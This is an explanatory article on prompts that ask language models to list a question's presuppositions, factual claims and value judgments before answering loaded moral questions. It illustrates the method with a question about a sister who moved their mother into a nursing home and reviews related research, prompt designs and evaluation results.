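# Asking language models to list assumptions before answering moral questions

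## What assumption-listing prompts are and where they come from

An assumption-listing prompt is an instruction to a language model to write out the assumptions in a question before answering it. It can be as short as one sentence added to the question. It is mainly used for loaded questions, whose wording contains a disputed premise, because answering them directly means accepting that premise.

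When a user asks "Was my sister wrong to abandon our mother in a nursing home?", a model that answers either "yes" or "no, she had good reasons" has agreed that the sister abandoned her mother. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) similarly argues that a user whose prompt presupposes that "climate lockdowns are necessary and inevitable" is asking the model to elaborate and justify that position, whatever the user thinks he is asking for. The nursing-home question is milder and more ordinary, and the person asking may not notice that it is slanted.

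### Three kinds of premise

"Premise" here means any item on the list that the model writes. The nursing-home question yields at least these:

| Premise | Kind | What would tell against it |
|---|---|---|
| The sister placed the mother in a nursing home | Presupposition | The mother arranged the move herself |
| The mother objected | Factual claim | Her own account of what she wanted |
| Care at home was possible | Factual claim | Her medical needs, the family's money and working hours |
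| Adult children owe their parents hands-on care | Value judgment | An argument that they owe good care, whoever gives it |
| Moving a parent into a home is a form of desertion | Value judgment | An argument that it can be a way of looking after her |

A presupposition is something that must be taken as true for a question to make sense as asked. Linguists often test for one by negating the sentence and checking whether the assumption remains. Someone who says either "My sister was wrong to abandon our mother" or "My sister was not wrong to abandon our mother" is assuming that the sister moved their mother somewhere. If she didn't, neither "yes" nor "no" is a proper answer to "Was my sister wrong to abandon our mother?"

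A factual claim is a premise that evidence could show to be true or false. The question would still make sense if the mother had gone willingly, so it does not presuppose that she objected. But someone who words it this way probably believes she did, and the verdict (the model's final moral answer, as distinct from its reasons) may well depend on whether she objected.

Value judgments concern what is good, bad, owed or permitted. A doctor's letter or bank statement can't settle whether children owe their parents hands-on care, and two people who agree on every fact about this family can still disagree about it.

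One item, "the sister abandoned our mother", doesn't fit neatly into any row. It is grammatically a presupposition, since it survives the negation test. Part of its content is factual (she moved her mother out and perhaps stopped visiting) and part is condemnation, because people don't use "abandon" for conduct they approve of. It is sensible to split it, as the table does, into the event and the judgment on the event. Even then, it isn't always clear what belongs in the first category. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) call it "inherently debatable" whether something counts as a presupposition, since that depends on what the people talking already share. Their paper, *CREPE*, presents a collection of Reddit questions with the false presuppositions marked, and their annotators disagreed largely because they read a question differently or brought different background knowledge to it. A model that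 files an item under the wrong heading has therefore not necessarily made a serious mistake, and leaving the item out is worse than misfiling it.

### Why the list needs a value judgment

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. He is usually read as making a logical point, that facts alone do not entail a moral conclusion. In the nursing-home case, suppose that the sister placed her mother in a home, that the mother objected, and that care at home was possible. Someone could accept all of this and still think the sister did nothing wrong, on the grounds that a daughter may put her own health or her children first. Concluding that she did wrong requires a further premise, such as "an adult child who can care for a parent at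 home ought to do so if the parent objects to a nursing home", and that premise is a value judgment.

Philosophers have tried to get around the gap between facts and value judgments. John Searle argued in 1964 that we can start from the fact that Jones said "I promise to pay you five dollars" and conclude, through steps about what promising is, that Jones ought to pay. A standard reply is that the word "promise" already contains the value judgment, because its meaning includes the rule that promises bind. "Abandon" works in the same way. If we accept it as a description, the condemnation seems to follow from the facts, but only because it was already part of the word's meaning. For someone listing premises, it hardly matters who is right, because the value judgment belongs on the list whether it is a separate premise or part of a word's meaning.

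People rarely state this premise in ordinary talk because they take it to be common ground. A brother who says "she put Mum in a home when she could have looked after her" expects his listener to assume that children owe their parents care, and saying so would sound pedantic or insulting. Yet this unstated premise is the one on which families and cultures are most likely to differ. Readers can also quickly check a model's list by looking for such a premise. If every item is a factual claim or a presupposition, the list is incomplete, because no verdict could follow from it.

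### The key assumptions check

People were listing their assumptions long before language models existed. The best-documented version of the practice is the key assumptions check, which intelligence analysts use. It is one of a set of "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step procedures meant to guard against biases in judgment. US agencies adopted these techniques more widely after their failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. *Key Assumptions Check*, an unofficial set of notes on the technique, gives four steps. The analyst writes down the current conclusion, states every premise that must be true for it to hold, challenges each one, and then keeps only the premises the conclusion requires, asking what information would overturn them.

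The notes illustrate this with the sniper attacks around Washington in 2002. Investigators first assumed that the sniper was a white man with military training, acting alone and driving a white van. That description contains five assumptions of very unequal strength. It was highly likely that the sniper was male, but the van was based on the report of a credible witness in an area with more than 70,000 registered white vans. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice, in a blue Chevrolet.

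Nobody seems to know whether the assumptions check works. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report by Artner, Girven and Bruce, found little or no evidence on whether any particular technique reduces the errors it targets. The three reviewed 29 CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014. Only six explicitly used a structured technique, and only one rested on an assumptions check. That assessment listed four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment, with the evidence for and against each and what would follow if that assumption were wrong. The reviewers thought it was effective, though better suited to specialists than to a senior official who wants one forecast. This was their opinion of a single paper, which they did not compare with one written without the check.

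Controlled tests exist only for related techniques, and the results are not very encouraging. Artner and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment in which "analysis of competing hypotheses", a method of scoring rival explanations against the evidence, reduced confirmation bias only among participants with no professional background in intelligence. They also cite academic studies of the devil's advocate, in which someone deliberately argues against the favoured view. This did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes it made them more confident in what they already believed. Dhami et al. (2019) still saw little evidence that structured techniques are effective, and their own test, which randomly assigned fifty analysts to use a technique or not, was also of competing hypotheses. The agencies have remained interested despite the lack of proof. *Aligning Forecasting Methods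 to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, May 2026) proposes tying forecasting methods more closely to these techniques.

The analogy with prompting is also loose, because an analyst running the check examines the assumptions behind her own conclusion, while a model with an assumption-listing prompt examines someone else's question before reaching any conclusion. A closer precedent is an exercise that the US Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) calls issue development, in which the analyst inspects the question itself before starting work. The primer warns against the "assumption driven" question and gives the example "When China launches rockets into Taiwan, will the Taiwanese government collapse?" The word "when" builds an assumption into this question, as "abandon" does in the nursing-home question. The primer's remedies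 include paraphrasing the question, turning it around, and repeatedly asking "why" of it until the real problem emerges.

According to *Key Assumptions Check*, Scott Roberts used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to run the check on a finished report about North Korean IT workers. The model listed about thirty assumptions of "varying quality" and often missed evidence for them elsewhere in the report. It may have missed this evidence mainly because Roberts had to enter the report in pieces.

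### Presuppositions in question answering

The other source is technical work on question answering. Around 2020, programs that answered factual questions often accepted false premises. Asked which linguist invented the lightbulb, Google answered Thomas Edison. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) pointed out that answering with any name endorses the false presupposition that a linguist invented it. They proposed generating a question's presuppositions, checking each against a source, and telling the user when one fails. They showed five raters different replies to 100 unanswerable questions, and the raters preferred replies that identified the failed presupposition to replies that only said the question was unanswerable.

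Kim and colleagues generated the presuppositions with grammatical rules, not with a language model. Certain words and constructions, called triggers, signal a presupposition. "Who did Jane talk to?" presupposes that Jane talked to someone, "Fred's sister" that Fred has a sister, and "I found out that Emma lied" that Emma lied. A program parsed each question, found the triggers and filled in a template for each one. It produced 162 presuppositions from 53 questions, of which 134 were valid. In one of the errors, the rules derived from "Bachelor's degree" that a bachelor has a degree.

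Verification was much harder. The best system judged correctly in 79% of cases whether a Wikipedia page supported a presupposition, while always guessing the more common label would have been correct in 78%. The improvement was larger on a measure that gives both labels equal weight, where the score rose from 0.44 to 0.60. Adding the presuppositions and the verification results to the input of a full question-answering system improved its performance slightly.

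Rules of this kind would do little for the nursing-home question. At best they would identify the presuppositions that the speaker has a sister and a mother. No trigger on the list would catch "abandon", and rules based on grammar can't detect a value judgment that the speaker never voices. Language models can, because they can propose premises from the meaning of a question as well as from its form. *PreWoMe* (Han, Park and Lee, 2023) kept the general plan but did every step by prompting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote out the presuppositions, commented on whether they held, and then answered using that commentary. This is very nearly an assumption-listing prompt, except that it covers factual assumptions.

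### Chain of thought

A list written before the answer can affect the answer because a language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each new piece depends on all the text before it, including the model's own. A model that first works through a problem in words therefore has those words as input when it answers. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that prompting models to write one greatly improved their results on arithmetic and other problems that take several steps. Developers later trained models to produce a chain of thought without being asked. These are called reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 (2024) was an early example, and by 2026 the leading models commonly worked this way. An assumption-listing prompt asks for a chain of thought on a prescribed subject. It may add less with a reasoning model than it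 did with earlier models, since a reasoning model might question the word "abandon" unprompted.

### The case for listing, and the doubt

The argument in favour is that people and models can reject a premise more easily once it is stated. After writing "this question treats the move to a nursing home as abandonment", a model can add that this description is disputed, and ask what the mother needed and what the sister could manage. The list also helps the reader. Artner and colleagues note that when analysts show their reasoning, readers can substitute their own assumptions and challenge the conclusion. A brother who reads "adult children owe their parents hands-on care" may realise that he and his sister have been arguing about this, even if the model's verdict doesn't change.

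But the list may be wrong. A model might attribute to the speaker a belief he does not hold, such as that the sister was after the inheritance, or it might list trivialities, such as that the speaker has a mother, and miss the one premise the verdict depends on. Even if the list is accurate, the model may give the same answer it would have given without it. Artner and colleagues warn that structured techniques used by people can decay into "box-checking exercises". Han and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4. On questions with false presuppositions, their full procedure raised the word overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers from 24.8 with no list to 30.0, on a 100-point scale. When they supplied the list of presuppositions without the commentary on whether each one held, the score was only 25.4.

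A direct test of the method would compare the same model's verdicts on loaded moral questions with and without an assumption-listing prompt, keeping everything else the same. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the available evidence comes from related work. Some researchers have given models stepwise prompts for moral cases. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) has the model derive a precept from a moral value and a scenario, and *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) has it go through the aspects of a scenario before deciding whether a given value supports or opposes it. In both, the prompt supplies the value, whereas the hard part of the nursing-home question is noticing which value the speaker has left unsaid. Comparisons of models with and without a chain of thought bear on whether reasoning first changes a verdict, but not on whether listing assumptions does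 so better than other preliminary writing. The research on false presuppositions is closest to the method, and its evidence applies best to the presuppositions and factual claims on a list and least to value judgments. Yu and colleagues told their annotators to discard subjective questions first, which would have excluded "Was my sister wrong?"

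## How the prompts are built

Assumption-listing prompts differ mainly in what happens between the list and the answer. In the simplest prompts, the model lists its assumptions and goes straight on to a verdict. Others split the work into several calls (a call is one request and its response), so that a program, a person or another model can check or change the list before the model answers. Most published prompts follow one of four designs.

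| Design | Input | Steps | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | The question, with an instruction to list | The model lists the premises, then answers | List and answer together |
| Two calls | The question, then the question plus the list | One call produces only the list; another produces the answer | An answer, with the list kept separately |
| Checked list | The question | The model extracts the premises, judges each one, then answers from those judgments | An answer that corrects or queries a premise where necessary |
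| Rewritten question | The question | The model turns each presupposition into a question of its own, then works through them in order | A verdict, if the answers to the plain questions allow one |

### Listing and answering in one response

An instruction for the one-response design could read, "Before you answer, list the events this question presupposes, the factual claims it relies on and the value judgments behind it. Then answer." The example below, like the later versions of the same case, is invented. It shows how a model might respond to "Was my sister wrong to abandon our mother in a nursing home?"

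- Presupposition: your sister moved your mother into a nursing home.
- Factual claims: your mother didn't want to go, and somebody could have looked after her at home.
- Value judgments: adult children owe their parents hands-on care, and moving a parent into a home is a way of deserting her.
- Answer: if your mother agreed to the move, or needed more care than the family could give, your sister did nothing wrong. If she overrode your mother's wishes when there was a workable alternative, you have a fair complaint.

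This design doesn't make the model use its list. The model could write the same premises and still conclude, "Yes, it was wrong of her to abandon your mother." The prompt might prevent this if it also told the model, for example, to point out any premise that would change the verdict and to avoid disputed words from the question.

The published templates for moral questions are more elaborate, and none simply has the model list the question's assumptions. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compares a range of prompting strategies and prints the templates. In its "First-Principles" template, the model breaks the scenario down into fundamental truths, examines how they bear on the value named in the prompt, "Conformity", draws a conclusion and summarises it. It then gives its confidence that the behaviour is unacceptable, from 0 to 1, and a label, "acceptable" or "unacceptable".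 In the nursing-home case, this template would lead the model to consider whether the sister did what people expect of a daughter, but no step has it consider whether that standard is right or whether the brother holds it.

Asking for "truths" doesn't guarantee a list of facts, either. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, which this template is derived from, reproduces a small Llama model's answer to the case of diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The model's list of fundamental truths included "Killing one person is wrong" alongside statements about what the lever does. That value judgment belongs on the list, but readers may take it as settled because it appears under the heading of truths.

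"Value-Grounded" templates put the values first. In the version Thomas and colleagues used, the model considers the scenario through the ten values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which include benevolence, tradition and security, and chooses a label. It then reconsiders the scenario through care ethics, a theory that stresses empathy and relationships, and states whether its choice still stands. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* paired four such value systems with eight ethical theories. The model will write plenty of value judgments this way, but they come from the supplied list, not the question. "Tradition" might lead the model to the idea that children should look after their parents, but no entry on the list would lead it directly to the idea that using a nursing home is desertion.

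Naming a value also influences the verdict. When Thomas and colleagues replaced "Conformity" with "Self-Direction", Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with Reddit users about who was at fault in a dispute fell by 2.3 percentage points with First-Principles and by 6.6 with Value-Grounded. These were single runs without error bars, so the smaller drop could be due to chance.

Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, took a different approach and had the model tell a story. Their template is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Writing in the first person, the model

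1. introduces a protagonist and says what that person knows,
2. names everyone the decision affects and what each has at stake,
3. follows each possible action at least two steps ahead for each of them,
4. says what remains uncertain about each of these futures, and
5. commits to a decision and explains why it is preferable.

In the nursing-home case, the sister would presumably be the protagonist, and the story would have to include the mother, the brother and anyone else who depends on her. The uncertainty step works well for finding unconfirmed factual claims, such as what the mother wanted. But the model isn't instructed to question the events it starts from, and it states values only in the last step, as reasons for a decision it is already making.

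Cooper and Velásquez's own tests of whether the story format makes a model accept bad premises were small, and the results were mixed. On questions with false premises, three of four models never accepted the premise under either prompt. The fourth, GPT-5.4-nano, accepted it in 6.7% of responses with the story format and in none with ordinary chain of thought. But on ten Reddit posts, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the poster's framing half the time with ordinary chain of thought and never with the story format.

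With only the uncertainty instruction deleted, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named fewer unknowns than with the full prompt in about 96% of comparisons, counting ties as half. With only the instruction about affected people deleted, it named fewer affected people in about 70%. Deleting either instruction hardly changed the other count. If the same is true of premises, a model will list few value judgments when the prompt doesn't mention them.

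### Listing in one call and answering in another

In the two-call design, the first prompt can ask for the list without mentioning an answer. This should make the model less likely to choose assumptions that support a particular answer, though the question alone may bias it toward one. Separating the calls also means that the brother could strike out a belief he doesn't hold before the model answers, or a developer could use a strong model for the list and a cheaper one for the answer.

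"Plan-and-Solve", another template in *ProMoral-Bench*, has two stages of this kind. According to the paper, the model first lists a few criteria, such as the severity of the harm, the person's intent and any mitigating context, and then applies them. But in the printed template, the first-stage instructions include making a plan, carrying it out and stating a final answer, so the second call may do little more than copy that answer. Keeping the stages separate requires forbidding an answer in the first call. The template also limits the model to the story and common moral principles, not outside facts. This stops the model from inventing details, but may also make it less likely to mention that the mother's wishes are missing from the story.

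The "Thought Experiment" template uses even more calls. The model writes questions about the case, answers them, drafts three summaries, picks one and then gives a verdict. On short scenarios this took more than 12,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with a few hundred at most for a direct question.

### Checking each premise before answering

The best-documented version of the checked list is PreWoMe, a procedure Han and colleagues built for factual questions. It has three steps, each with its own prompt and, in the main experiments, six worked examples.

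The extraction prompt tells the model to find the assumptions implicit in a question and adds that thinking about the question's intention will help. One worked example is "When did the great depression began before world war 1?" The assumptions listed for it are that there was a period called the Great Depression, that there was a conflict called World War 1, and that the Depression began before the war. A program then adds the same item to every list: "There is a clear and single answer to the question."

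Next, the model reads the question with its list of assumptions and writes "feedback", which identifies any false assumption, and an "action", which is an instruction for answering. In this case, the action is to correct the mistake about the dates and respond on that basis. The model then receives the question, the feedback and the action, but not the list, and replies that the Depression began in 1929, after the war.

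The added item is meant to catch ambiguous questions. If the model is asked who won the war between Ethiopia and Italy, it can mark the item as false, because there were two wars with different winners, and then give the winner of each. This would be useful for moral questions, which often have no single clear answer, but GPT-4 recognised only 36% of ambiguous questions this way.

Later steps depend heavily on earlier ones. When Han and colleagues left out the list and had GPT-4 write its feedback directly from the question, the procedure no longer improved results on questions with false presuppositions. Mistakes in earlier steps also carry forward. GPT-3.5 wrote in its feedback that Muhammad Ali and Michael Dokes had never fought, then repeated this to the user. They had boxed an exhibition in 1977, and when asked directly, the same model said they had fought.

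*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) describes several shorter and longer variants. In "FP Identification", the model lists nothing and only says whether the question contains a false presupposition before answering. "Question to Statement" adds a first step in which the model turns the question into a declarative sentence and extracts the presuppositions from that. "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" would become "A linguist invented the lightbulb", which makes the false claim explicit. The conversion is less helpful for a yes-or-no question. "Was my sister wrong to abandon our mother?" would become "My sister was wrong to abandon our mother", which contains the presupposition that she abandoned her but also asserts the verdict the brother is asking about. A careless extraction step would list that verdict as something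 he takes for granted.

Run through a checked list modelled on PreWoMe, the nursing-home question might produce the following feedback:

| Premise | Feedback |
|---|---|
| The sister moved the mother into a home | The brother reports it; accept for now |
| The mother objected | Unknown |
| Care at home was possible | Unknown |
| Adult children owe their parents hands-on care | Disputed; evidence can't settle it |
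| Moving a parent into a home is desertion | Disputed, and contained in the word "abandon" |
| There is a clear and single answer | False; it depends on the rows above |

The action would be to describe the move in neutral words, ask about the two unknowns, and say that the rest depends on what children owe their parents. The answer might read: "I wouldn't call it abandonment yet. Did your mother want to stay at home, and could anyone have cared for her there? If both are true, you and your sister may disagree about how much a daughter has to give up, and people differ on that."

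This is a better reply than a bare yes or no, but getting it requires changing the method. PreWoMe's feedback treats a presupposition as either valid or false, and most rows in the table are neither. A checker for moral questions also needs the labels "unknown" for private facts and "disputed" for values. Without them the model has to guess, and Wang and colleagues found that models doing this kind of checking tend to reject whatever they can't confirm. A model could then tell a man that his mother never objected to the move.

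### Rewriting the question

The remaining design removes the presuppositions from the question. Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025) developed it in *If We May De-Presuppose* to check factual claims against a source document. Their example is the claim that a Bollywood film won an Oscar in 1928. A model asked to break this into questions may write "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?", which presupposes that there were Oscars that year (the first were in 1929) and that a Bollywood film won one. A further prompt turns this into a sequence: was there an Oscar in 1928; if so, did a Bollywood film win it; if so, which one? A reasoning model then reads the claim, the document and the questions and decides whether the document supports the claim.

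Roy Dipta and Ferraro tested this with three differently worded instructions for the final decision. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims, so guessing would score 50.

| Claims | Instruction | No questions | Ordinary questions | Presupposition-free questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | SG2 | 73.7 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
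| Biomedical | SG1 | 72.3 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| Biomedical | MiniCheck | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| Wikipedia | SG2 | 76.4 | 79.3 | 79.0 |
| Wikipedia | SG1 | 73.4 | 78.2 | 76.4 |
| Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.7 | 81.7 | 82.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from breaking the claim into questions. Rewriting those questions to remove presuppositions added at most one point in these tests, and on the Wikipedia claims it lowered the score with two of the three instructions. On a smaller set of 300 biomedical claims, it added a little under a point each time. The paper reports that removing presuppositions improves results in every setting, but this is true only in comparison with using no questions at all.

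Roy Dipta and Ferraro also wanted results to depend less on how someone words the instruction. On the biomedical claims, presupposition-free questions reduced the gap between the best and worst instruction from 5.2 points to 1.8, but ordinary questions reduced it to 1.5. According to another model that they used as a judge, the questions covered 87% to 89% of the separate parts of the Wikipedia claims. They did not check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions.

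In another result relevant to the checked list, accuracy often fell when the model answered each question before deciding on the claim. The researchers suspect that wrong intermediate answers led to errors in the final step, as happened with GPT-3.5 and the boxing match. Models seem to be better at splitting up a question than at judging the parts.

A rewrite of the nursing-home question might be: "Did my sister arrange for our mother to move into a nursing home? If so, did our mother want to go? Could anyone have cared for her at home? Was the move wrong?" This has the advantage of removing the word "abandon", which a model that only lists premises may keep using, but it also removes the value judgment. The final question sounds neutral, yet the model still needs a standard to answer it, and the rewrite doesn't prompt it to state one. A rewrite for moral questions should therefore include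 the standard as a question: "What do adult children owe a parent who needs care?"

### Which premises each template elicits

None of these templates reliably elicits all three kinds of premise. Templates from question answering elicit what the wording presupposes but miss the values, and templates for moral questions don't lead the model to question the scenario as described.

| Template | Presuppositions | Factual claims | Value judgments |
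|---|---|---|---|
| PreWoMe, Question to Statement | Yes | Only those the wording implies | Not requested |
| Presupposition-free questions | Yes, as questions | Yes, as questions | Not requested |
| First-Principles | Accepted as facts | Those in the story | One value, supplied by the prompt |
| Value-Grounded | Accepted | Few | Many, from a supplied list |
| Plan-and-Solve | Accepted | Those in the story | As criteria for judging |
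| Narration-of-Thought | Accepted | Yes, including unknown ones | Only as reasons for the decision |

A prompt could fill these gaps by combining the two methods. It would use PreWoMe's extraction step to find assumptions in the question's wording and Narration-of-Thought's uncertainty step to identify missing facts, then also ask for the value judgment needed to reach the verdict.

### Order, format, length and visibility

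The model should normally list its assumptions before giving a verdict, because afterwards it can only use the list to defend or revise that verdict. A prompt can undermine this order by supplying the answer. The First-Principles template printed in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* gives the model the correct label at the outset and tells it to reason towards that label. The paper explains that this was deliberate when producing examples to train smaller models, but that in its ordinary tests the models had to find the label themselves, so printing this version was probably a mistake. Anyone who copied the template would get assumptions chosen to fit a known answer.

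Some templates put the reflection after the answer. In "Self-Correct", from *ProMoral-Bench*, the model answers, criticises its answer and revises it, up to three times. The instruction for the criticism step is to review the previous answer "and find mistakes", which implies that there are some. This may be one reason the strategy did so badly in that comparison.

A fixed format, with a heading or a pair of tags for each kind of premise, lets a program extract the items and makes it harder for the model to skip the value judgments. It can also lead the model to fill a heading with something trivial. The format of the verdict matters as much, because a model that must end with "acceptable" or "unacceptable" can't answer that the question rests on a mistake, however good its list is. The Reddit task in *ProMoral-Bench* is less restrictive, because its five labels include one for "nobody" and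 one for cases that need more information.

GPT-4 produced 395 presuppositions for the 150 questions that Han and colleagues checked by hand, or between two and three per question. Moral questions probably need a few more, since the nursing-home question has five. A long list is not necessarily more thorough; in the trolley case, the small Llama model repeated the same point about the lever several times. Instead of setting a number, the prompt can borrow a condition from the key assumptions check and ask the model to include a premise only if the verdict would change without it.

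Whether to show the list depends on the user. If the brother sees it, he can correct it, but he may resent being told that he thinks his sister deserted their mother when he only picked a strong word. Designs that use several calls let a developer hide the list and show only the answer, as PreWoMe does, but then users can't catch a premise the model made up. A reasonable compromise is to show, in ordinary sentences, the one or two premises the verdict depends on.

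### Standing instructions from developers

Users don't always have to ask, because a developer can put a similar instruction in the system prompt. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. In the May 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4, it told the model that a person's message may contain a false statement or presupposition and that the model should check this if uncertain. Anthropic revises these prompts as it releases new models, so current ones may not include this instruction.

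The instruction resembles a checked list, but it doesn't require the model to write anything down, and it leaves the model to determine when it is uncertain. It also covers only what can be false, so a model following it literally might check whether the mother really went into a nursing home and still accept that putting her there was abandonment.

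## Whether the listed premises are accurate and complete

A false premise can belong on the list if the asker assumes it. If the brother believes that his mother objected to the nursing home, "the mother objected" accurately describes his assumption, even if she chose the home herself. But the same item misrepresents him if he knows she went willingly and he just dislikes nursing homes. The model therefore needs to establish what the asker assumes before checking whether it is true, since correcting a belief he doesn't hold is of little use.

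### Precision and recall

Researchers commonly score lists by precision, the share of listed premises that the question contains, and recall, the share of the question's premises that appear on the list. Both require a reference list, which a person normally writes. The table below compares an invented reference list of ten premises for the nursing-home question with a model's list of eight.

| Premise | Reference list | Model's list |
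|---|---|---|
| The sister moved the mother into a home | Yes | Yes |
| The decision was the sister's | Yes | Yes |
| The mother objected | Yes | Yes |
| Care at home was possible | Yes | Yes |
| The mother is worse off in the home | Yes | No |
| The sister rarely visits | Yes | No |
| Adult children owe their parents hands-on care | Yes | Yes |
| Moving a parent into a home is desertion | Yes | Yes |
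| The sister's job and family are no excuse | Yes | No |
| Caring for the mother was the sister's duty more than the brother's | Yes | No |
| The sister wanted the mother's money | No | Yes |
| The sister hid the move from the family | No | Yes |

Six of the model's eight items match the reference list, so its precision is 6/8, or 75%. The reference list has ten items, so its recall is 6/10, or 60%. A model can easily raise one score in ways that lower the other. If it listed only the move itself, its precision would be 100% and its recall 10%. If it listed everything it could think of, its recall would rise and its precision would probably fall.

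Neither score reflects how much an item matters. The model in this example missed the premise that caring for the mother was more the sister's duty than the brother's. That may be the most important item in the table, because a brother who could have taken his mother in himself has a weaker complaint. Recall would have been the same if the model had included this premise and missed "the mother objected" instead.

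### Typical errors

The most harmless error is listing something trivial, such as "the speaker has a mother". This doesn't lower precision, because the question does assume it. Trivial items are especially common when a model has to make an argument logically valid, so that the premises guarantee the conclusion. *ReviewScore* (2025) describes a system that does this to find misinformed points in peer reviews. A program checks that the conclusion follows, and the paper notes that the model often has to add an "if … then" premise that is trivially true. In moral arguments, the added premise may not be trivial. "If the mother objected and care at home was possible, then the sister did wrong" makes the brother's argument valid, but it restates what he and his sister disagree about.

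Invented beliefs are worse. The model reads a motive into a strong word like "abandon", such as the sister's interest in the money. The brother may then spend his reply defending himself against a claim he never made, or he may adopt it.

A model can also phrase a value judgment as a fact. "Nursing homes are for people whose families can't cope" sounds like a description of the residents, but in this argument it is a rule about who should live there. A scorer might match it to "moving a parent into a home is desertion" and count it as correct, while a reader might look for statistics to check it. The small Llama model's "fundamental truth" about killing was this kind of mistake.

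The most serious error is to leave out the premise that the verdict depends on. A list can omit many premises, because people state only part of what they rely on, even when they argue at length. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) presents a collection of arguments that a model broke down into premises and a conclusion. In three groups, whose arguments averaged about 250 to 330 words, the model identified eight or nine premises per argument, of which 36% to 40% were implicit. A one-line question leaves almost all of its premises implicit.

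### How often the asker really assumes what is listed

On factual questions, models rarely list a presupposition that isn't there. Han and colleagues checked GPT-4's lists by hand and judged that the questions did assume 99% of the listed items. Kim and colleagues' grammatical rules reached 83%, though on different questions. But GPT-4's lists were short and stayed close to the wording, which makes high precision easier, and nobody counted the presuppositions it missed. The result probably carries over to premises close to the wording of a moral question, such as "the sister moved the mother into a home", but it is weak evidence about premises the wording only suggests, such as "the mother objected".

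A yes or no may be the wrong way to score items of that kind. Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, studied sentences such as "If John flies to London, his sister will pick him up", which clearly assumes that John has a sister. "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit" is less clear, since it may assume only that he has a wetsuit if he dives. They had 120 people and four models, including GPT-5, rate how likely the presuppositions of 90 such sentences were to be true, on a scale from 0 to 7. Another model then judged the reasoning behind each model's ratings against a checklist based on linguistic theory.

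The models whose ratings were closest to people's often reasoned incoherently, and those that reasoned better gave less human-like ratings. The reasoning scores are approximate, because the judging model agreed with two linguistics students on only 79% of a sample of decisions. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about premise lists that come with explanations, because a model may explain persuasively why the brother must think his mother objected when most people wouldn't take his question that way.

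The largest check for value judgments is *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties relevant to 31,000 situations that people had typed into an earlier moral-advice program. For "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", the listed values include honesty, which counts against the lie, and the friend's well-being, which counts in favour. Three crowdworkers reviewed each item in a tenth of the data, and all three rated the item as good in 91% of cases.

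The score is high, but the reviewers judged whether a value was relevant to the situation, which is an easier test than whether the person asking had assumed it. Sorensen and colleagues trained a smaller model on this data and gave it the case of a driver who honks ten times at someone who cut him off. Its list included a "duty to express displeasure". A driver could appeal to such a duty, but few people describing the incident would take it for granted.

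### How much the lists leave out

Sorensen and colleagues also asked the reviewers to add anything GPT-4 had missed, and they did so only 0.35% of the time. This is weak evidence of almost perfect recall because the reviewers saw GPT-4's list first. Approving a list is much easier than noticing what is missing from it, and crowdworkers have little reason to look. A better test would have people write their own list before they see the model's.

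*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides lists of this kind. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote marking criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas, at least 20 for each and 23,018 in all. A second expert reviewed each set. The criteria have weights from 3, for something a good answer must contain, to −3, for something that would ruin it. These weights partly solve the problem that recall treats all omissions alike.

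The largest group of criteria, "Identifying", covers the relevant considerations and the assumptions behind them. According to the instructions, a good response makes no unwarranted assumptions, such as about other people's motives, and states any assumption it needs. A response that said the sister was after the money would fail the first requirement.

Chiu and colleagues scored the chains of thought of 14 reasoning models on 500 of the dilemmas. The models met 52.7% of the Identifying criteria on average, from 32.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69.1% for the larger of two Qwen3 models. They met 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health assistance, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to consider the patients.

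Models may notice more than half of what matters, because some developers release only summaries of their models' reasoning, which may omit points in the full text. People don't cover everything on the experts' lists either. For 30 of the dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues had two groups of experts write essays of about 500 words defending opposite conclusions. The best essays averaged 0.53 for one side and 0.55 for the other on the overall scale, where a perfect response scores 1. Even careful essays by trained philosophers therefore fall well short of full marks, though the similar averages suggest that the criteria don't favour either conclusion.

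The models also weren't asked for a list. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write marking criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had done. They measured how much of the content of the experts' criteria appeared in each model's list and compared this with the model's score for an ordinary written analysis.

| Model | List (%) | Written analysis (%) |
|---|---|---|
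| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
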